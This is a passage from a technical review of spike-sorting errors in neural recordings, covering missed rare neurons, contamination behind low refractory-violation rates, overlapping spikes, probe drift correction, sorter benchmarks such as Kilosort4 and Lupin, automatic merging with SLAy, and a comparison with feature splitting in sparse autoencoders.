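Neurons that fired less than once every two seconds were the hardest to detect in the simulations. In crowded recordings, the experts missed about 80% of them, compared with about 50% of the busier neurons. The scoring rule probably explains part of the gap, since a cluster that merges two neurons normally counts as detecting only the one with more spikes.

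Sorters are also biased towards neurons that fire often. They usually describe each spike by the few measurements that vary most across the recording, and the most active neurons largely determine which measurements those are. The sorter may therefore leave out a measurement that distinguishes only a rarely firing neuron. Removing the large clusters and sorting the remaining spikes might help, but Pedreira and colleagues warn that the large clusters may already contain the rarely firing neuron's spikes.

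In *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings*, Suárez-Barrera, Bayones and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of describing spikes, UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which links each spike to the ones most like it and draws a map that keeps linked spikes close together. A small group of similar spikes can form a separate cluster on this map, however many spikes the other neurons fire. When the team deleted 80% of one neuron's spikes in a simulation of three neurons, UMAP still scored about 0.8 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, which keeps the directions with the most variation, started from a lower score and lost accuracy much faster.

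The team then used both methods to sort recordings from three areas of monkey cortex. UMAP gave more neurons than PCA in every area: 134 versus 60, 228 versus 145, and 129 versus 96. Many of the additional neurons fired rarely. However, nobody knows how many neurons these recordings contain, and a method that mistakenly split single neurons into several would also report more.

Individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. In one experiment, monkeys compared the lengths of two time intervals, and a unit found with PCA seemed to carry almost no information about the first. UMAP divided it into two units. One fired more after longer intervals and the other fired less, so merging them had hidden both responses. Splitting a single bursting neuron would be unlikely to produce two units with opposite responses. Suárez-Barrera and colleagues did not compare their method with Kilosort4, a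 recent sorter that also groups spikes through a network of nearest neighbours, so UMAP may not have the same advantage over current sorters as it has over PCA.

### Contamination behind a low violation rate

Without ground truth, experimenters look for merges by counting refractory violations, pairs of spikes in one unit that are closer together than a neuron's refractory period allows. Many studies accept a unit if violations make up less than a fixed share of its spikes, typically between 0.1 and 1%. In *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, Vincent and Economo (2024) showed that this share is a poor measure of contamination, the proportion of a unit's spikes that belong to other neurons (one minus its precision).

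Most foreign spikes cause no violation, because they don't land within a refractory period before or after a genuine spike. Vincent and Economo assume a refractory period of 2.5 milliseconds for mouse neurons, which makes a 5-millisecond window around each genuine spike. A foreign spike has about a 2% chance of landing in such a window if the main neuron fires 4 times a second, and about a 10% chance if it fires 20 times a second.

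For two neurons that fire independently at steady rates, the share of violations v is

v = 2τf C(1 − C)

where τ is the refractory period, f is the unit's total firing rate and C is its contamination. Solving for C gives

C = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2v/(τf)))

The table applies this formula to units that all have the same violation rate, 0.5%.

| Unit's firing rate (spikes a second) | Contamination |
|---|---|
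| 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 4 | 50% |

At 3 spikes a second, two neurons cannot produce that many violations on average, so the unit probably contains spikes from at least three neurons. Vincent and Economo put its contamination at about 50%. A violation-rate cut-off of 0.5% would accept a slow unit in which nearly half the spikes come from other neurons, but reject a unit that fires 40 times a second with a violation rate of 0.6%, although only 3% of its spikes come from other neurons.

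The formula underestimates contamination if one neuron tends to be active while the other is quiet, because their spikes seldom occur close together. In simulated units that fired twice a second, the same violation rate corresponded to 13 to 36% contamination, depending on how much the neurons' active periods overlapped. Vincent and Economo extended the formula to account for this by using other units in the recording as stand-ins for the unknown source of the foreign spikes.

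Chance also affects these estimates, because violations are rare. An hour of recording gives an estimate within about 20% of the true contamination only if the unit fires more than about 5 times a second. Units that fire once or twice a second would need hundreds of minutes. Averages over many units are far more reliable, so Vincent and Economo applied their method to 12 public datasets from mice. The median contamination ranged from 3.1% in the cleanest dataset to 50% in the worst, with an average of 12.9%. These figures cannot be used to rank the laboratories or their sorters, because some groups may have discarded bad units before publishing.

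Deleting the spikes that cause refractory-period violations hides a unit's contamination but removes little of it. A unit that fires 10 times a second for an hour has 36,000 spikes. At 11.3% contamination, about 4,060 of them are foreign, but only about 180 cause a violation. Even if an experimenter deleted exactly those 180, the violation rate would drop to zero but contamination would fall only to 10.8%.

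Vincent and Economo consider missed spikes less of a concern than spikes wrongly included from other neurons, because a unit that loses spikes usually keeps its overall pattern of activity. That is reasonable if the losses are random, but losses from overlaps are not random because they depend on when neighbouring neurons fire.

### When two spikes add up

Spikes often overlap where many neurons fire quickly. Suppose neurons fire independently 20 times a second, and two spikes overlap if they come within half a millisecond of each other. The window around each spike is one millisecond long, and the chance that a given neighbour fires in it is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. With 20 neighbours, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the neurons fired 5 times a second instead, it would be about 10%. The spikes of neurons that tend to fire together overlap more often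 than this.

Clustering programs have trouble with overlaps because a combined spike may lie far from the centre of every neuron's cluster. Suppose a program records the height of each spike on two electrodes. Neuron A's spikes lie around (100, 20) µV and neuron B's around (30, 90) µV. If both neurons fire at once, the voltages add, and the point lands near (130, 110). It is then 95 µV from the centre of A's cluster and 102 µV from B's, too far to belong to either if the noise is 10 µV. Its distance from A's centre equals the size of B's spike, so neighbours with larger spikes move the point further. If one neuron fires slightly later than the other, the point moves, and overlaps with different delays form a curve between and beyond the two clusters.

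Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings*, showed that spike sorting missed overlapping spikes in recordings from the primate retina. Their clustering method generally discarded the combined spikes as outliers, so both neurons lost a spike. If two neurons fire together often enough, the combined spikes may instead form their own cluster, and the sorter reports a neuron that doesn't exist.

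A composite latent resembles such a fictitious neuron more than it resembles an over-merged unit, because the fictitious neuron arises when two sources often occur together, whether or not they look alike.

### False correlations between independent neurons

Overlapping spikes can make unrelated neurons appear to influence each other. In *Failure in identification of overlapping spikes from multiple neuron activity*, Bar-Gad, Ritov and colleagues (2001) studied the globus pallidus of monkeys, a deep brain structure whose neurons fire 40 to 100 times a second. When two neurons were recorded on different electrodes, their cross-correlogram was flat in more than 95% of cases, as expected of neurons that fire independently. Pairs recorded on the same electrode showed a dip around zero delay, surrounded by a peak that lasted about as long as the neurons' refractory periods.

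Missed overlaps cause the dip directly, but they also produce the peak. If neurons A and B fire independently and the sorter loses both spikes whenever they fire in the same millisecond, then A did not fire in the same millisecond as any B spike the sorter reports. A is therefore not recovering from a spike at that moment and is slightly more likely than usual to fire in the next few milliseconds. B has just fired and cannot fire again yet, so it can't obscure A's next spike. Both effects raise the number of A spikes that the sorter reports shortly after a B spike.

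If each neuron fires with probability p in any millisecond, the sorter reports A firing with probability p/(1 − p) in the milliseconds just after a surviving B spike, and p(1 − p) at long delays. For neurons that fire 60 times a second, p is 0.06, so A would seem to fire about 64 times a second just after B and 56 times a second at long delays. A's apparent firing rate is therefore 13% higher just after B, even though the two neurons have no effect on each other.

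Real sorters miss spikes over a window longer than one millisecond, which makes the false peak larger. Bar-Gad and colleagues calculated the peak's size as a share of the recorded firing rate for typical neurons in three brain areas. They assumed that sorting during the recording misses more overlapping spikes than sorting afterwards.

| Brain area | Recorded rate (spikes a second) | False peak, sorting during the recording | False peak, sorting afterwards |
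|---|---|---|---|
| Globus pallidus | 60 | 71% | 35% |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 25 | 19% | 12% |
| Cortex | 5 | 3% | 2% |

The figures for cortex are reassuring only as averages, because cortical neurons can briefly fire more than 100 spikes a second, often in synchrony with their neighbours. Experimenters tend to be most interested in those moments.

Overlaps also create false patterns over longer periods. Many neurons in the globus pallidus pause for half a second to three seconds at a time. The sorter misses fewer of a neuron's spikes while its neighbour is pausing, so more of the detected spikes fall in those pauses, and the two neurons seem to tend to fire at different times. In a simulation, a neighbour with a rhythm of 80 cycles a second caused a trace of that rhythm to appear in the detected spikes of a neuron that fired at random. Even a neighbour too faint for the sorter to identify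 can have these effects.

An experimenter deciding whether to merge two units can also mistake the dip for a refractory gap, because two separate neurons on the same electrode can produce a gap with a peak beside it. The width of the gap helps to distinguish two neurons from one neuron split into two units, because overlaps mainly affect delays of up to a millisecond or two, and many neurons' refractory periods last longer.

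### Fitting overlapping spikes together

Pillow and colleagues found the same dip between neighbouring retinal cells. These cells tend to fire within about 5 milliseconds of each other, so their cross-correlograms had a broad peak, but clustering produced a dip in the middle of it, extending about a millisecond to each side. The dip was deeper when the neighbour's spikes were larger, as expected from the geometry of overlapping spikes.

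To recover the missing spikes, the team developed binary pursuit, a form of template matching that takes its first templates from clustering. It adds or removes one spike at a time, choosing the change that most improves a score, until no change helps. The score combines how poorly the templates fit the recording with a fixed penalty for each spike, which is higher for neurons that fire rarely.

In the example of neurons A and B, explaining the combined spike with A alone leaves an error as large as B's spike, 95 µV. The misfit is half the square of that error divided by the noise variance, which is 45. If the signal has 20,000 samples a second and B fires 20 times a second, B spikes in one of every 1,000 samples, and adding each of its spikes carries a penalty of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The algorithm adds B's spike because this penalty is much smaller than the misfit of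 45 that would remain without it. If B's spike measured only 30 µV, leaving it out would add 4.5 to the misfit, which is less than the penalty, so the algorithm would omit it.

Some sorters penalize every spike, which is a form of sparsity penalty, so their missed spikes resemble feature absorption more closely than those of sorters that only cluster.

Binary pursuit found more spikes than clustering for each of the 293 cells compared, and it shrank or removed the notch. But for many cells it also increased refractory violations, so some of the added spikes were false. Moderately raising the penalty for each spike brought violations below clustering's level and still left a shallower notch than clustering did. In a small fraction of cell pairs, a false peak replaced the notch, probably because the two cells' spikes were too similar to separate.

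Pillow and colleagues also used the penalty per spike to judge a unit without ground truth. They changed the firing rate that the algorithm assumed for a cell and counted how many spikes it found. The count stayed stable for a well-isolated cell, even when they raised or lowered the assumed rate tenfold, but varied widely for a poorly isolated one. In simulated data, cells whose counts varied more had higher error rates.

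Garcia, Buccino and Yger (2022), in *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?*, measured how well complete sorters handle overlaps. They simulated half-hour recordings of 20 neurons near a probe with 32 electrodes, and calculated recall separately for different lags between two spikes, up to 2 milliseconds either way. They also grouped pairs of neurons by the cosine similarity of their templates:

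similarity = (T₁ · T₂) / (‖T₁‖ ‖T₂‖)

T₁ and T₂ are the two templates, each written as a single list of voltages across all the electrodes. The similarity is 1 if the templates have the same shape, 0 if they have nothing in common, and negative if one tends to go up where the other goes down.

Most sorters had an overall accuracy of about 0.95, but recall fell as the lag between spikes shrank and generally as the templates became more alike. Kilosort 1 and 2 performed best, even when template similarity exceeded 0.8. Spyking-circus also did well but lost some accuracy on similar templates. HerdingSpikes and IronClust, which group spikes by density and aren't designed to separate overlaps, did much worse. Tridesclous, YASS and Kilosort 3 use template matching but still missed nearly simultaneous spikes from neurons with quite different templates. The Kilosort 3 result was surprising because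 its developers said that its matching step had not changed, so the cause may lie in its preprocessing or clustering.

All the sorters did poorly when the similarity was negative. One neuron's upward swing can then cancel part of the other's downward swing, which leaves a smaller pulse that is harder to detect.

A sorter can reach an accuracy of 0.95 and still miss many overlapping spikes. If 10% of a neuron's spikes overlap with others and the sorter misses half of them, recall drops by only five percentage points. But those missed spikes are the ones an experimenter needs to study synchrony. For some sorters, including HerdingSpikes and IronClust, the error in the cross-correlogram exceeded 50% at small lags.

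Garcia and colleagues also tested firing rates of 5, 10 and 15 spikes a second, with three levels of correlation between neurons. For every sorter except YASS, recall at a given lag hardly changed. A higher firing rate produces more overlaps, so a sorter that misses the same proportion of them misses more spikes in total. The sorters had correct templates in most cases, which suggests that the errors arose mainly when they assigned individual spikes.

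A simpler repair is to subtract one unit's spikes from the recording and sort the remainder again. *Parameterization of intraoperative human microelectrode recordings* (2025) reports that this increased the number of detected spikes by more than 13% at one site in a human brain. The method could not separate spikes whose peaks coincided completely, and some of the recovered spikes may have belonged to a different unit.

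### Overlaps during bursts in awake mice

A neuron's spikes change shape during bursts, when it fires fastest, so a sorter may face an overlap and an altered spike shape at the same time. Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) made paired recordings in awake mice for *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*. Most earlier tests of sorters used simulations, anaesthetised animals or tissue outside the body, and the team concludes that such tests probably overestimate how well sorters work in the awake brain.

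Spike sorters missed spikes most often where bursts coincided with overlaps. A spike late in a burst may already fit its neuron's template badly. If another neuron's spike overlaps it, a third template may fit the summed waveform better than the correct two do.

Most of the missed spikes seem to have crossed the detection threshold, but the sorter had put them in other units with low precision. Saccomano and colleagues found that merging could not cleanly recover these spikes. In an invented example, a neuron fires 1,000 spikes. Its main unit holds 800 of them and nothing else, while a second unit holds 150 of them along with 850 spikes from other neurons. Merging the two raises recall from 0.80 to 0.95, but precision falls from 1.00 to 0.53 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.51. The bursting neuron of Harris and colleagues was different because a person could reunite its spikes by merging three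 clusters with few foreign spikes.

These misses resemble feature absorption because another unit or latent takes over the missing cases. However, the receiving units have low precision because they hold spikes from a mixture of sources, whereas an absorbing latent may respond to one particular word.

Saccomano and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the false positives came from overlaps that the sorter resolved wrongly. One such mistake can cause two errors, since one neuron loses a spike and another gains one it never fired. If this happens repeatedly during bursts, the second neuron will seem to fire in step with the first, and an experimenter could mistake the pattern for a connection between them. Saccomano and colleagues recommend sorters that model how spikes change during bursts and report how uncertain each assignment is, especially when spikes overlap.

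## Probe drift and the automatic merging of split units, 2016 to 2026

Probe drift, the movement of the electrodes relative to the brain, can change a neuron's spikes for the rest of the recording, whereas a burst changes them for a fraction of a second. Drift became a serious problem for spike sorting as silicon probes gained hundreds of closely spaced electrodes and experimenters began relying on automatic sorters such as Kilosort, which appeared in 2016.

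According to SpikeInterface's *Motion/drift correction*, drift is common when the probe is inserted just for that session. In the monkey recordings used to test *MEDiCINe*, a program for estimating drift, the animal's body movements probably changed the pressure inside its skull, which shifted the surface of the brain. Fixing the probe to the skull for weeks does not prevent drift, because the brain still moves and the tissue reacts to the implant.

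### How a small shift changes a spike

In an invented example, a column of electrodes sits 20 micrometres (µm) apart, and a neuron lies 30 µm to the side of the column. Its spikes are 100 µV high on an electrode directly beside it, and their height falls with the square of the distance. On an electrode z µm above or below the neuron, the height in microvolts is therefore

100 × 30² / (30² + z²)

The neuron starts level with the middle of three electrodes, and then the tissue moves up. The table's last column gives the straight-line distance between the three new heights and the original three.

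| Shift of the tissue | Top electrode | Middle electrode | Bottom electrode | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 µm | 69 µV | 100 µV | 69 µV | 0 µV |
| 5 µm | 80 µV | 97 µV | 59 µV | 15 µV |
| 10 µm | 90 µV | 90 µV | 50 µV | 30 µV |
| 20 µm | 100 µV | 69 µV | 36 µV | 55 µV |

With 10 µV of noise, a 5 µm shift moves the neuron's spikes by 1.5 times the noise, and a 20 µm shift moves them by 5.5 times. If the tissue jumps 20 µm halfway through the recording, the spikes form two separate clouds, and the sorter reports an early unit and a late unit. Slow drift spreads the spikes into one long cloud, which a clustering program may split at any point.

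A neuron midway between two electrodes can be split even if nothing moves. After the 10 µm shift in the example, the top and middle electrodes both record 90 µV, so noise determines which one shows the larger peak. Many sorters first group spikes by the electrode where they are largest and cluster each group separately, so this neuron's spikes would be divided between two groups. In *Evaluation and resolution of many challenges of neural spike sorting*, Hall, Herzfeld and Lisberger (2021) show a simulated neuron that produced two templates in this way. Their sorter has a separate step to find and combine such duplicates.

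The early and late units resemble feature splitting because they divide one neuron's spikes with almost no overlap. But the division between them depends only on when the tissue moved, whereas two narrow latents may really differ in meaning.

Drift can also make two neurons look alike. Suppose a second neuron of the same size lies 20 µm above the first. Before the jump, its spikes measure 100, 69 and 36 µV on the three electrodes, the same as the first neuron's spikes after the jump. A sorter that ignores time could put the second neuron's early spikes and the first neuron's late spikes in one unit. Counting refractory violations would not reveal the mixture, because the two neurons' spikes in that unit come from different periods.

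For the same reason, spike timing does little to show whether an early unit and a late one should be merged. The refractory gap that justified merging a bursting neuron's clusters is visible only if both clusters are active during the same period. An early unit and a late unit barely overlap in time, so their cross-correlogram is nearly empty at every short delay, whether they come from one neuron or two.

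### Estimating the movement

Sorters can correct for drift because tissue movement shifts many neurons together. Kilosort2.5 was the first sorter to make this correction before sorting. According to SpikeInterface, the idea comes from image registration, which aligns successive pictures of the same scene.

The program makes an image from the voltage recording. It estimates the depth of each spike by comparing its size on neighbouring electrodes, then counts how many spikes came from each depth during a short time window. Neurons that keep firing produce bands in this profile that move up and down with the tissue.

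An obvious way to follow them is to measure the shift from each window to the next and add up the results, but small errors then accumulate. DREDge, an algorithm that Windolf, Sellers and colleagues (2025), in *DREDge*, introduced for this task, compares many pairs of windows, including ones far apart. For each pair it finds the shift that best lines up the two profiles. In its simplest form, the method then chooses the positions p that minimise

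Σ (Dᵢⱼ − (pⱼ − pᵢ))²

where Dᵢⱼ is the measured shift from window i to window j, and pᵢ is the position of the tissue in window i. Suppose the tissue seems to rise 4 µm from the first window to the second, 3 µm from the second to the third, and 10 µm from the first to the third. These measurements cannot all be right, since 4 and 3 make 7. The best-fitting positions are 0, 5 and 9 µm, which miss each measurement by just 1 µm.

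*DREDge* can estimate a single movement for the whole probe or different movements at different depths. It can also use the slow voltage swings that sorters normally filter out. These swings are present even when few neurons are firing, and they can reveal movements faster than one cycle a second, which occur during brain surgery in people. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* used the slow signal to track the cortex during operations, shifted the recordings to compensate, and then sorted them with Kilosort, which yielded 16 to 115 units per participant.

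Estimates based on spikes need many active neurons close together, so they are less reliable in quiet stretches of tissue. Some recordings are difficult for other reasons. *MEDiCINe* was tested on four monkey sessions that earlier methods had handled poorly, and it did better on them, though the results were judged only by eye.

### Shifting the recording or the templates

Once the program has an estimate of the movement, it can shift the recording back to where it would have been without drift. Most sorters do this by interpolation, which replaces each electrode's voltage with a weighted average of the voltages nearby:

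corrected voltage at electrode c = Σₖ wₖ yₖ(t)

Here yₖ(t) is the voltage on electrode k, and the weights wₖ depend on c and on the estimated position of the tissue at time t. Kilosort's version, called kriging, gives the most weight to the electrodes closest to where c would have been.

In the invented example, a 10 µm shift leaves the neuron halfway between the top and middle electrodes. To undo the shift, the program must estimate what an electrode level with the neuron would have recorded. The true value is 100 µV, but averaging the two neighbours gives 90 µV. The corrected pattern is 70, 90 and 70 µV, compared with the original 69, 100 and 69 µV. Interpolation reduces the error from 30 µV to about 10 µV, which is still as large as the noise.

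Averaging also changes the noise. If the noise on the two electrodes is independent, its standard deviation falls from 10 µV to about 7 µV halfway between them, but stays at 10 µV when the tissue is in its original position. The corrected recording is therefore blurrier at some times than at others, and a neuron's spikes still vary with the movement.

Interpolation works well for comparing average waveforms. In an example from *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings*, it raised the correlation between spike waveforms recorded on different days from 0.89 to 0.97. But template matching classifies individual spikes, and small mismatches leave residuals that it can misclassify as spikes from other neurons.

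A sorter can instead leave the recording alone and shift the templates. *DARTsort* (Boussard, Windolf and colleagues, 2023) builds the estimated drift into its model of the spikes, so the waveform it predicts for a neuron changes with the position of the probe. Templates are averages of many spikes and contain less noise than the recording, so they should be easier to interpolate accurately. They also contain far less data, which leaves time for better interpolation methods.

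Hall and colleagues' sorter tracks units without estimating the movement. It divides the recording into five-minute segments, each overlapping the previous one by two and a half minutes. It sorts each segment separately, because spikes are assumed to change little within five minutes, and then links the units from one segment to the next. The method can follow changes in spike size as well as movement, but it is slow and works best with 32 channels or fewer.

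### Losses after correction

In their 2026 benchmark, Garcia and colleagues measured how much accuracy sorters lose to drift even after correction. They simulated half-hour recordings of 500 neurons along a 384-channel probe. Each recording had a still version and a drifting version, with the same neurons firing at the same times. In the drifting version, all the neurons moved together along a random path. They estimated this movement with DREDge and corrected for it by kriging. A perfect correction would have made the two versions identical.

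They first tested four clustering methods, giving each the exact times of all the spikes so that detection errors could not affect the result. Even without movement, the best method found only 420 of the 500 neurons. Most of the neurons it missed had spikes that were small compared with the noise. A low firing rate mattered less, unlike in the single-wire simulations of Pedreira and colleagues.

All four methods did much worse on the corrected recordings. The version of Kilosort4's clustering, which sorts small stretches of the probe separately, produced especially many units below the 0.8 accuracy needed to count as well detected.

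Template matching also performed worse, even when the team supplied perfect templates for the neurons' original positions. Garcia, Windolf and colleagues had found in an earlier benchmark, *A Modular Implementation to Handle and Benchmark Drift Correction* (2024), that sorters lost accuracy even when given the true movement, so poor movement estimates were not the main cause. The 2026 study therefore examined interpolation by running one matching method under five conditions.

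| Recording | Templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Still | Estimated from the recording | Highest |
| Still | True | About the same as with estimated templates |
| Drifting, then interpolated | Fixed | Lowest |
| Drifting | Estimated, then interpolated | About the same as interpolating the recording |
| Drifting | True at every position | Between the still and interpolated conditions |

For the fourth condition, the team copied each template at 1 µm steps, from 100 µm below its original position to 100 µm above it. The matching program then used the copy that fitted the estimated movement at that moment. Despite the theoretical advantages of interpolating templates, this was hardly more accurate than interpolating the recording. The interpolated templates still differed visibly from the true ones.

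The last condition is impossible in a real experiment, because nobody knows what a neuron's spikes would look like from every position, but it separates two kinds of loss. The gap between results with true and interpolated templates is the loss from interpolation. The gap that remains between drifting and still recordings, even with true templates, must have another cause. Plausibly, some neurons drifted to places where their spikes were smaller or looked more like a neighbour's. Better interpolation would therefore recover only part of the loss from drift.

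Garcia and colleagues advise experimenters to limit movement during the recording, and to turn correction off if the estimated movement is below 10 µm. They give the 10 µm figure as an opinion. In the invented example, interpolation still helped at 10 µm, but that example had only one neuron and the movement was known exactly. Denser electrodes also seem to help, since the loss of well-detected units was smaller in simulations of Neuropixels 2.0, whose electrodes are closer together along the probe than on the original Neuropixels.

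### Kilosort4 and Lupin

The same study combined the methods that did best at each step into a new sorter, Lupin. Lupin takes its spike detection from Kilosort, its clustering from a sorter called MountainSort and its template matching from YASS. In the simulations, Lupin was more accurate than Kilosort4 with and without drift, although both sorters lost many neurons when the tissue moved.

Drift also changed the kinds of error. Kilosort4 produced many false positive units, meaning units with an agreement below 0.2 with every neuron, and more of them in motion-corrected recordings than in still ones. Lupin produced fewer. In further simulations with four other electrode layouts, Lupin found neurons about as well as Kilosort4 but again produced fewer false positives and redundant units, especially with drift.

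Some false positive units consist of real spikes, as in the earlier 850-to-150 split. Suppose drift moves a neuron through six positions and the sorter makes a separate unit from its spikes at each one. If each unit contains a sixth of the neuron's spikes and no others, its precision is perfect but its accuracy is only 0.17. Under the scoring rules, these would count as one undetected neuron and six false positives, and the results would not show that the sorter had split the neuron. Some of Kilosort4's extra false positives may therefore be fragments of real neurons.

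Part of Lupin's advantage may come from its clustering step, which deletes small clusters that are likely to be noise. The comparison kept every unit in Kilosort4's output, but experimenters often discard poor units before analysing a recording, which would remove some of Kilosort4's false positives.

Lupin also had an advantage over Kilosort4 in this comparison, because the team had chosen its parts using the same kind of simulated recording. Reviewers of the first version of *Opening the black box* warned that a sorter assembled this way might not do as well on other data. They also objected that the simulator was too simple and the ten-minute recordings too short. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds would produce only about 60 spikes in that time. The final version used half-hour recordings and added the other electrode layouts and three real recordings, but kept the simple simulator.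 The evidence that drift harms sorting is stronger than the evidence that Lupin is the best sorter, because all the sorters tested lost accuracy with drift.

### What other benchmarks measured

SpikeForest, the first large benchmark, provided much less evidence about drift. Magland and colleagues ran ten sorters on the 650 recordings in their database. No sorter was consistently the best. IronClust, Kilosort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS were each among the most accurate on at least six of the 13 groups of recordings in the main results.

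The paired recordings in SpikeForest lasted between 1 and 36 minutes, which leaves little time for slow drift. Yger, Spampinato and colleagues (2018) made some of them for *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes*, recording for only a few minutes at a time, and saw no strong drift. Most of SpikeForest's evidence about drift therefore came from simulations, some with steady movement and others with sudden jumps. IronClust did particularly well on these, though its developers had access to SpikeForest's recordings while working on it.

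SpikeForest's scoring also hid some of the errors that drift causes. It scored each true neuron by its best-matching unit and ignored the other units. A sorter that found 100 neurons and 10 spurious units would score the same as one that found the same neurons equally well and 200 spurious units. Magland and colleagues noticed that Kilosort2 produced the most false positive units in the simulated recordings, but their results table did not count them. The score also could not distinguish a split from missed spikes. A neuron divided equally between two units that contain no other spikes has an accuracy of 0.5, and so does a neuron with half its spikes missing from the output.

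Drift creates a different problem for hybrid data, because the added spikes have to move with the real ones. The experimenter must first estimate the drift and interpolate the spikes to match. A sorter that uses the same motion-correction method then has an unfair advantage, because it can undo exactly the changes the experimenter made.

Laquitaine, Imbeni and colleagues (2024), in *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, used a more detailed simulation, with a large number of connected cortical neurons that differ in type, layer and firing rate. Modern sorters isolated only about 10% of the neurons within 50 µm of the probe, a much lower share than 420 out of 500.

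The two figures measure different things. The 420 neurons came from a test of clustering alone, in which the program was given the time of every spike. The 10% came from complete sorters, which also had to detect the spikes, and it is a share of all the neurons expected near the probe from anatomy. It is in line with the older estimate for single wires, which was also under a tenth. Detailed simulations have weaknesses too. Garcia and colleagues point out that almost all the available cell models come from tissue outside the body, where spikes differ from those in a living brain.

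Laquitaine and colleagues also tested whether the missing neurons matter by presenting different stimuli to the model and measuring how well the neurons' activity distinguished them. Having only a tenth of the neurons did not in itself make the stimuli harder to distinguish. But sorters found some neurons more readily than others, depending on a neuron's firing rate, the spatial extent of its spikes, its layer, and whether it excited or inhibited other neurons. These biases reduced the ability to distinguish stimuli by nearly half. A sorter could thus find more neurons and still give a worse picture of the tissue if the additional neurons made the sample less representative.

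### Merging split units automatically

If drift or bursting has split a neuron's spikes across several units, the experimenter can try to merge those units after sorting, though merging cannot cleanly recover spikes assigned to units dominated by other neurons. Checking every pair by hand is impractical with hundreds of units, since 500 units make 124,750 pairs. Koukuntla, DeWeese and colleagues developed SLAy (Spike-sorting Lapse Amelioration System), described in *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting*, to find and merge split units automatically. SLAy both compares the units' waveforms and tests their timing.

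SLAy compares waveforms using a neural network that turns each one into a short list of numbers, taking into account where on the probe the spike appeared. Units with similar lists are candidates for merging. The network can learn complicated relationships between waveforms, which plausibly helps it match a spike to the same neuron after the spike has become both smaller and broader. A direct comparison of voltages would treat that change as a mismatch.

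The timing test compares the units' cross-correlogram with the one expected if their spikes were unrelated. SLAy measures the difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest distance that counts must move, averaged over all counts, to turn one histogram into the other. Suppose 100 pairs of spikes are expected to fall into five delay bins, 20 in each, but the middle bin is empty and the next one holds 40. Moving 20 counts by one bin restores the expected shape, so the distance is 20 × 1 / 100, or 0.2 bins. If the extra counts were two bins from the middle, the distance would be 0.4 bins.

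A large distance shows that the two units' spikes are related in time, as the early and late spikes of a burst are. But one neuron exciting another can have the same effect, so the timing test cannot justify a merge unless the waveforms are also similar. When drift splits one neuron into an early unit and a late unit, the cross-correlogram contains few counts, so the decision must depend mainly on the waveforms, which the drift has changed.

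Koukuntla and colleagues tested SLAy on recordings from various animals, brain areas and probes. They first split units artificially, so that they knew which ones belonged together. SLAy rejoined most of them without merging unrelated units, and did substantially better than an existing merging program. This fairly tests how well SLAy repairs those splits, but real bursts and drift may divide a neuron differently.

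The team then compared SLAy with human curators on the original recordings. SLAy found about 95% of the merges the curators had made, and curators agreed with about 90% of the merges SLAy suggested. SLAy took less than ten minutes per recording.

However, agreement with curators doesn't measure accuracy against ground truth. If a recording contained 100 split neurons and the curators noticed 60, SLAy could find 95% of their merges by repairing only 57, and the 95% figure wouldn't measure how it handled the other 40. If the curators wrongly merged two neurons, SLAy would get credit for doing the same. Such shared mistakes are likely because SLAy and the curators both judge units by their waveforms and cross-correlograms. Koukuntla and colleagues themselves describe manual curation as poorly reproducible, and one of the nine people in the study by Harris and colleagues had split a bursting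 neuron in two.

These limits also apply to benchmarks that use automatic curation in place of ground truth. For their three real recordings, Garcia and colleagues measured over-splitting by counting the merges that SLAy suggested. They used Bombcell and UnitRefine to label units as good, mixed or noise. Lupin and Kilosort4 produced similar numbers of good units on average, and Lupin produced fewer noisy ones. But Bombcell's default settings and the UnitRefine model both came from Neuropixels recordings sorted with Kilosort4, so which units they label as good may depend partly on how Kilosort4 sorts. A sorter that split neurons in a way SLAy does not detect would also appear to split fewer neurons than it does.

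## Feature splitting compared with over-split neurons, 2023 to 2026

Researchers discovered feature splitting by training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting among the documented failures of SAEs and notes that an SAE can score well on common evaluations despite it.

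Together, the three base64 latents covered roughly the same text as the single one. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. Other latents split in a similar way. The small dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had a narrower version for writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

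Because the split latents were interpretable, Bricken and colleagues read splitting as finer resolution. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight groups with similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each group with one broad latent. The number of latents would then matter less, because even a small dictionary would give a usable summary. But latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they did not form a strict hierarchy.

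Splitting one neuron's spikes into two units is an error, not finer resolution, because both units come from one cell. Feature splitting is therefore comparable to over-splitting only if SAEs also split things that have no real parts.

### Splitting data that has no parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dataset of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2, and each point has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The clouds barely overlap, and neither contains smaller clusters.

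The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. For each weight λ of the sparsity penalty, the team searched for the encoder settings that minimised this dictionary's loss. They compared it with a dictionary of 1,000 latents whose directions they drew at random from a rescaled copy of the data, tuning only the scale. The random dictionary had a lower loss for every λ.

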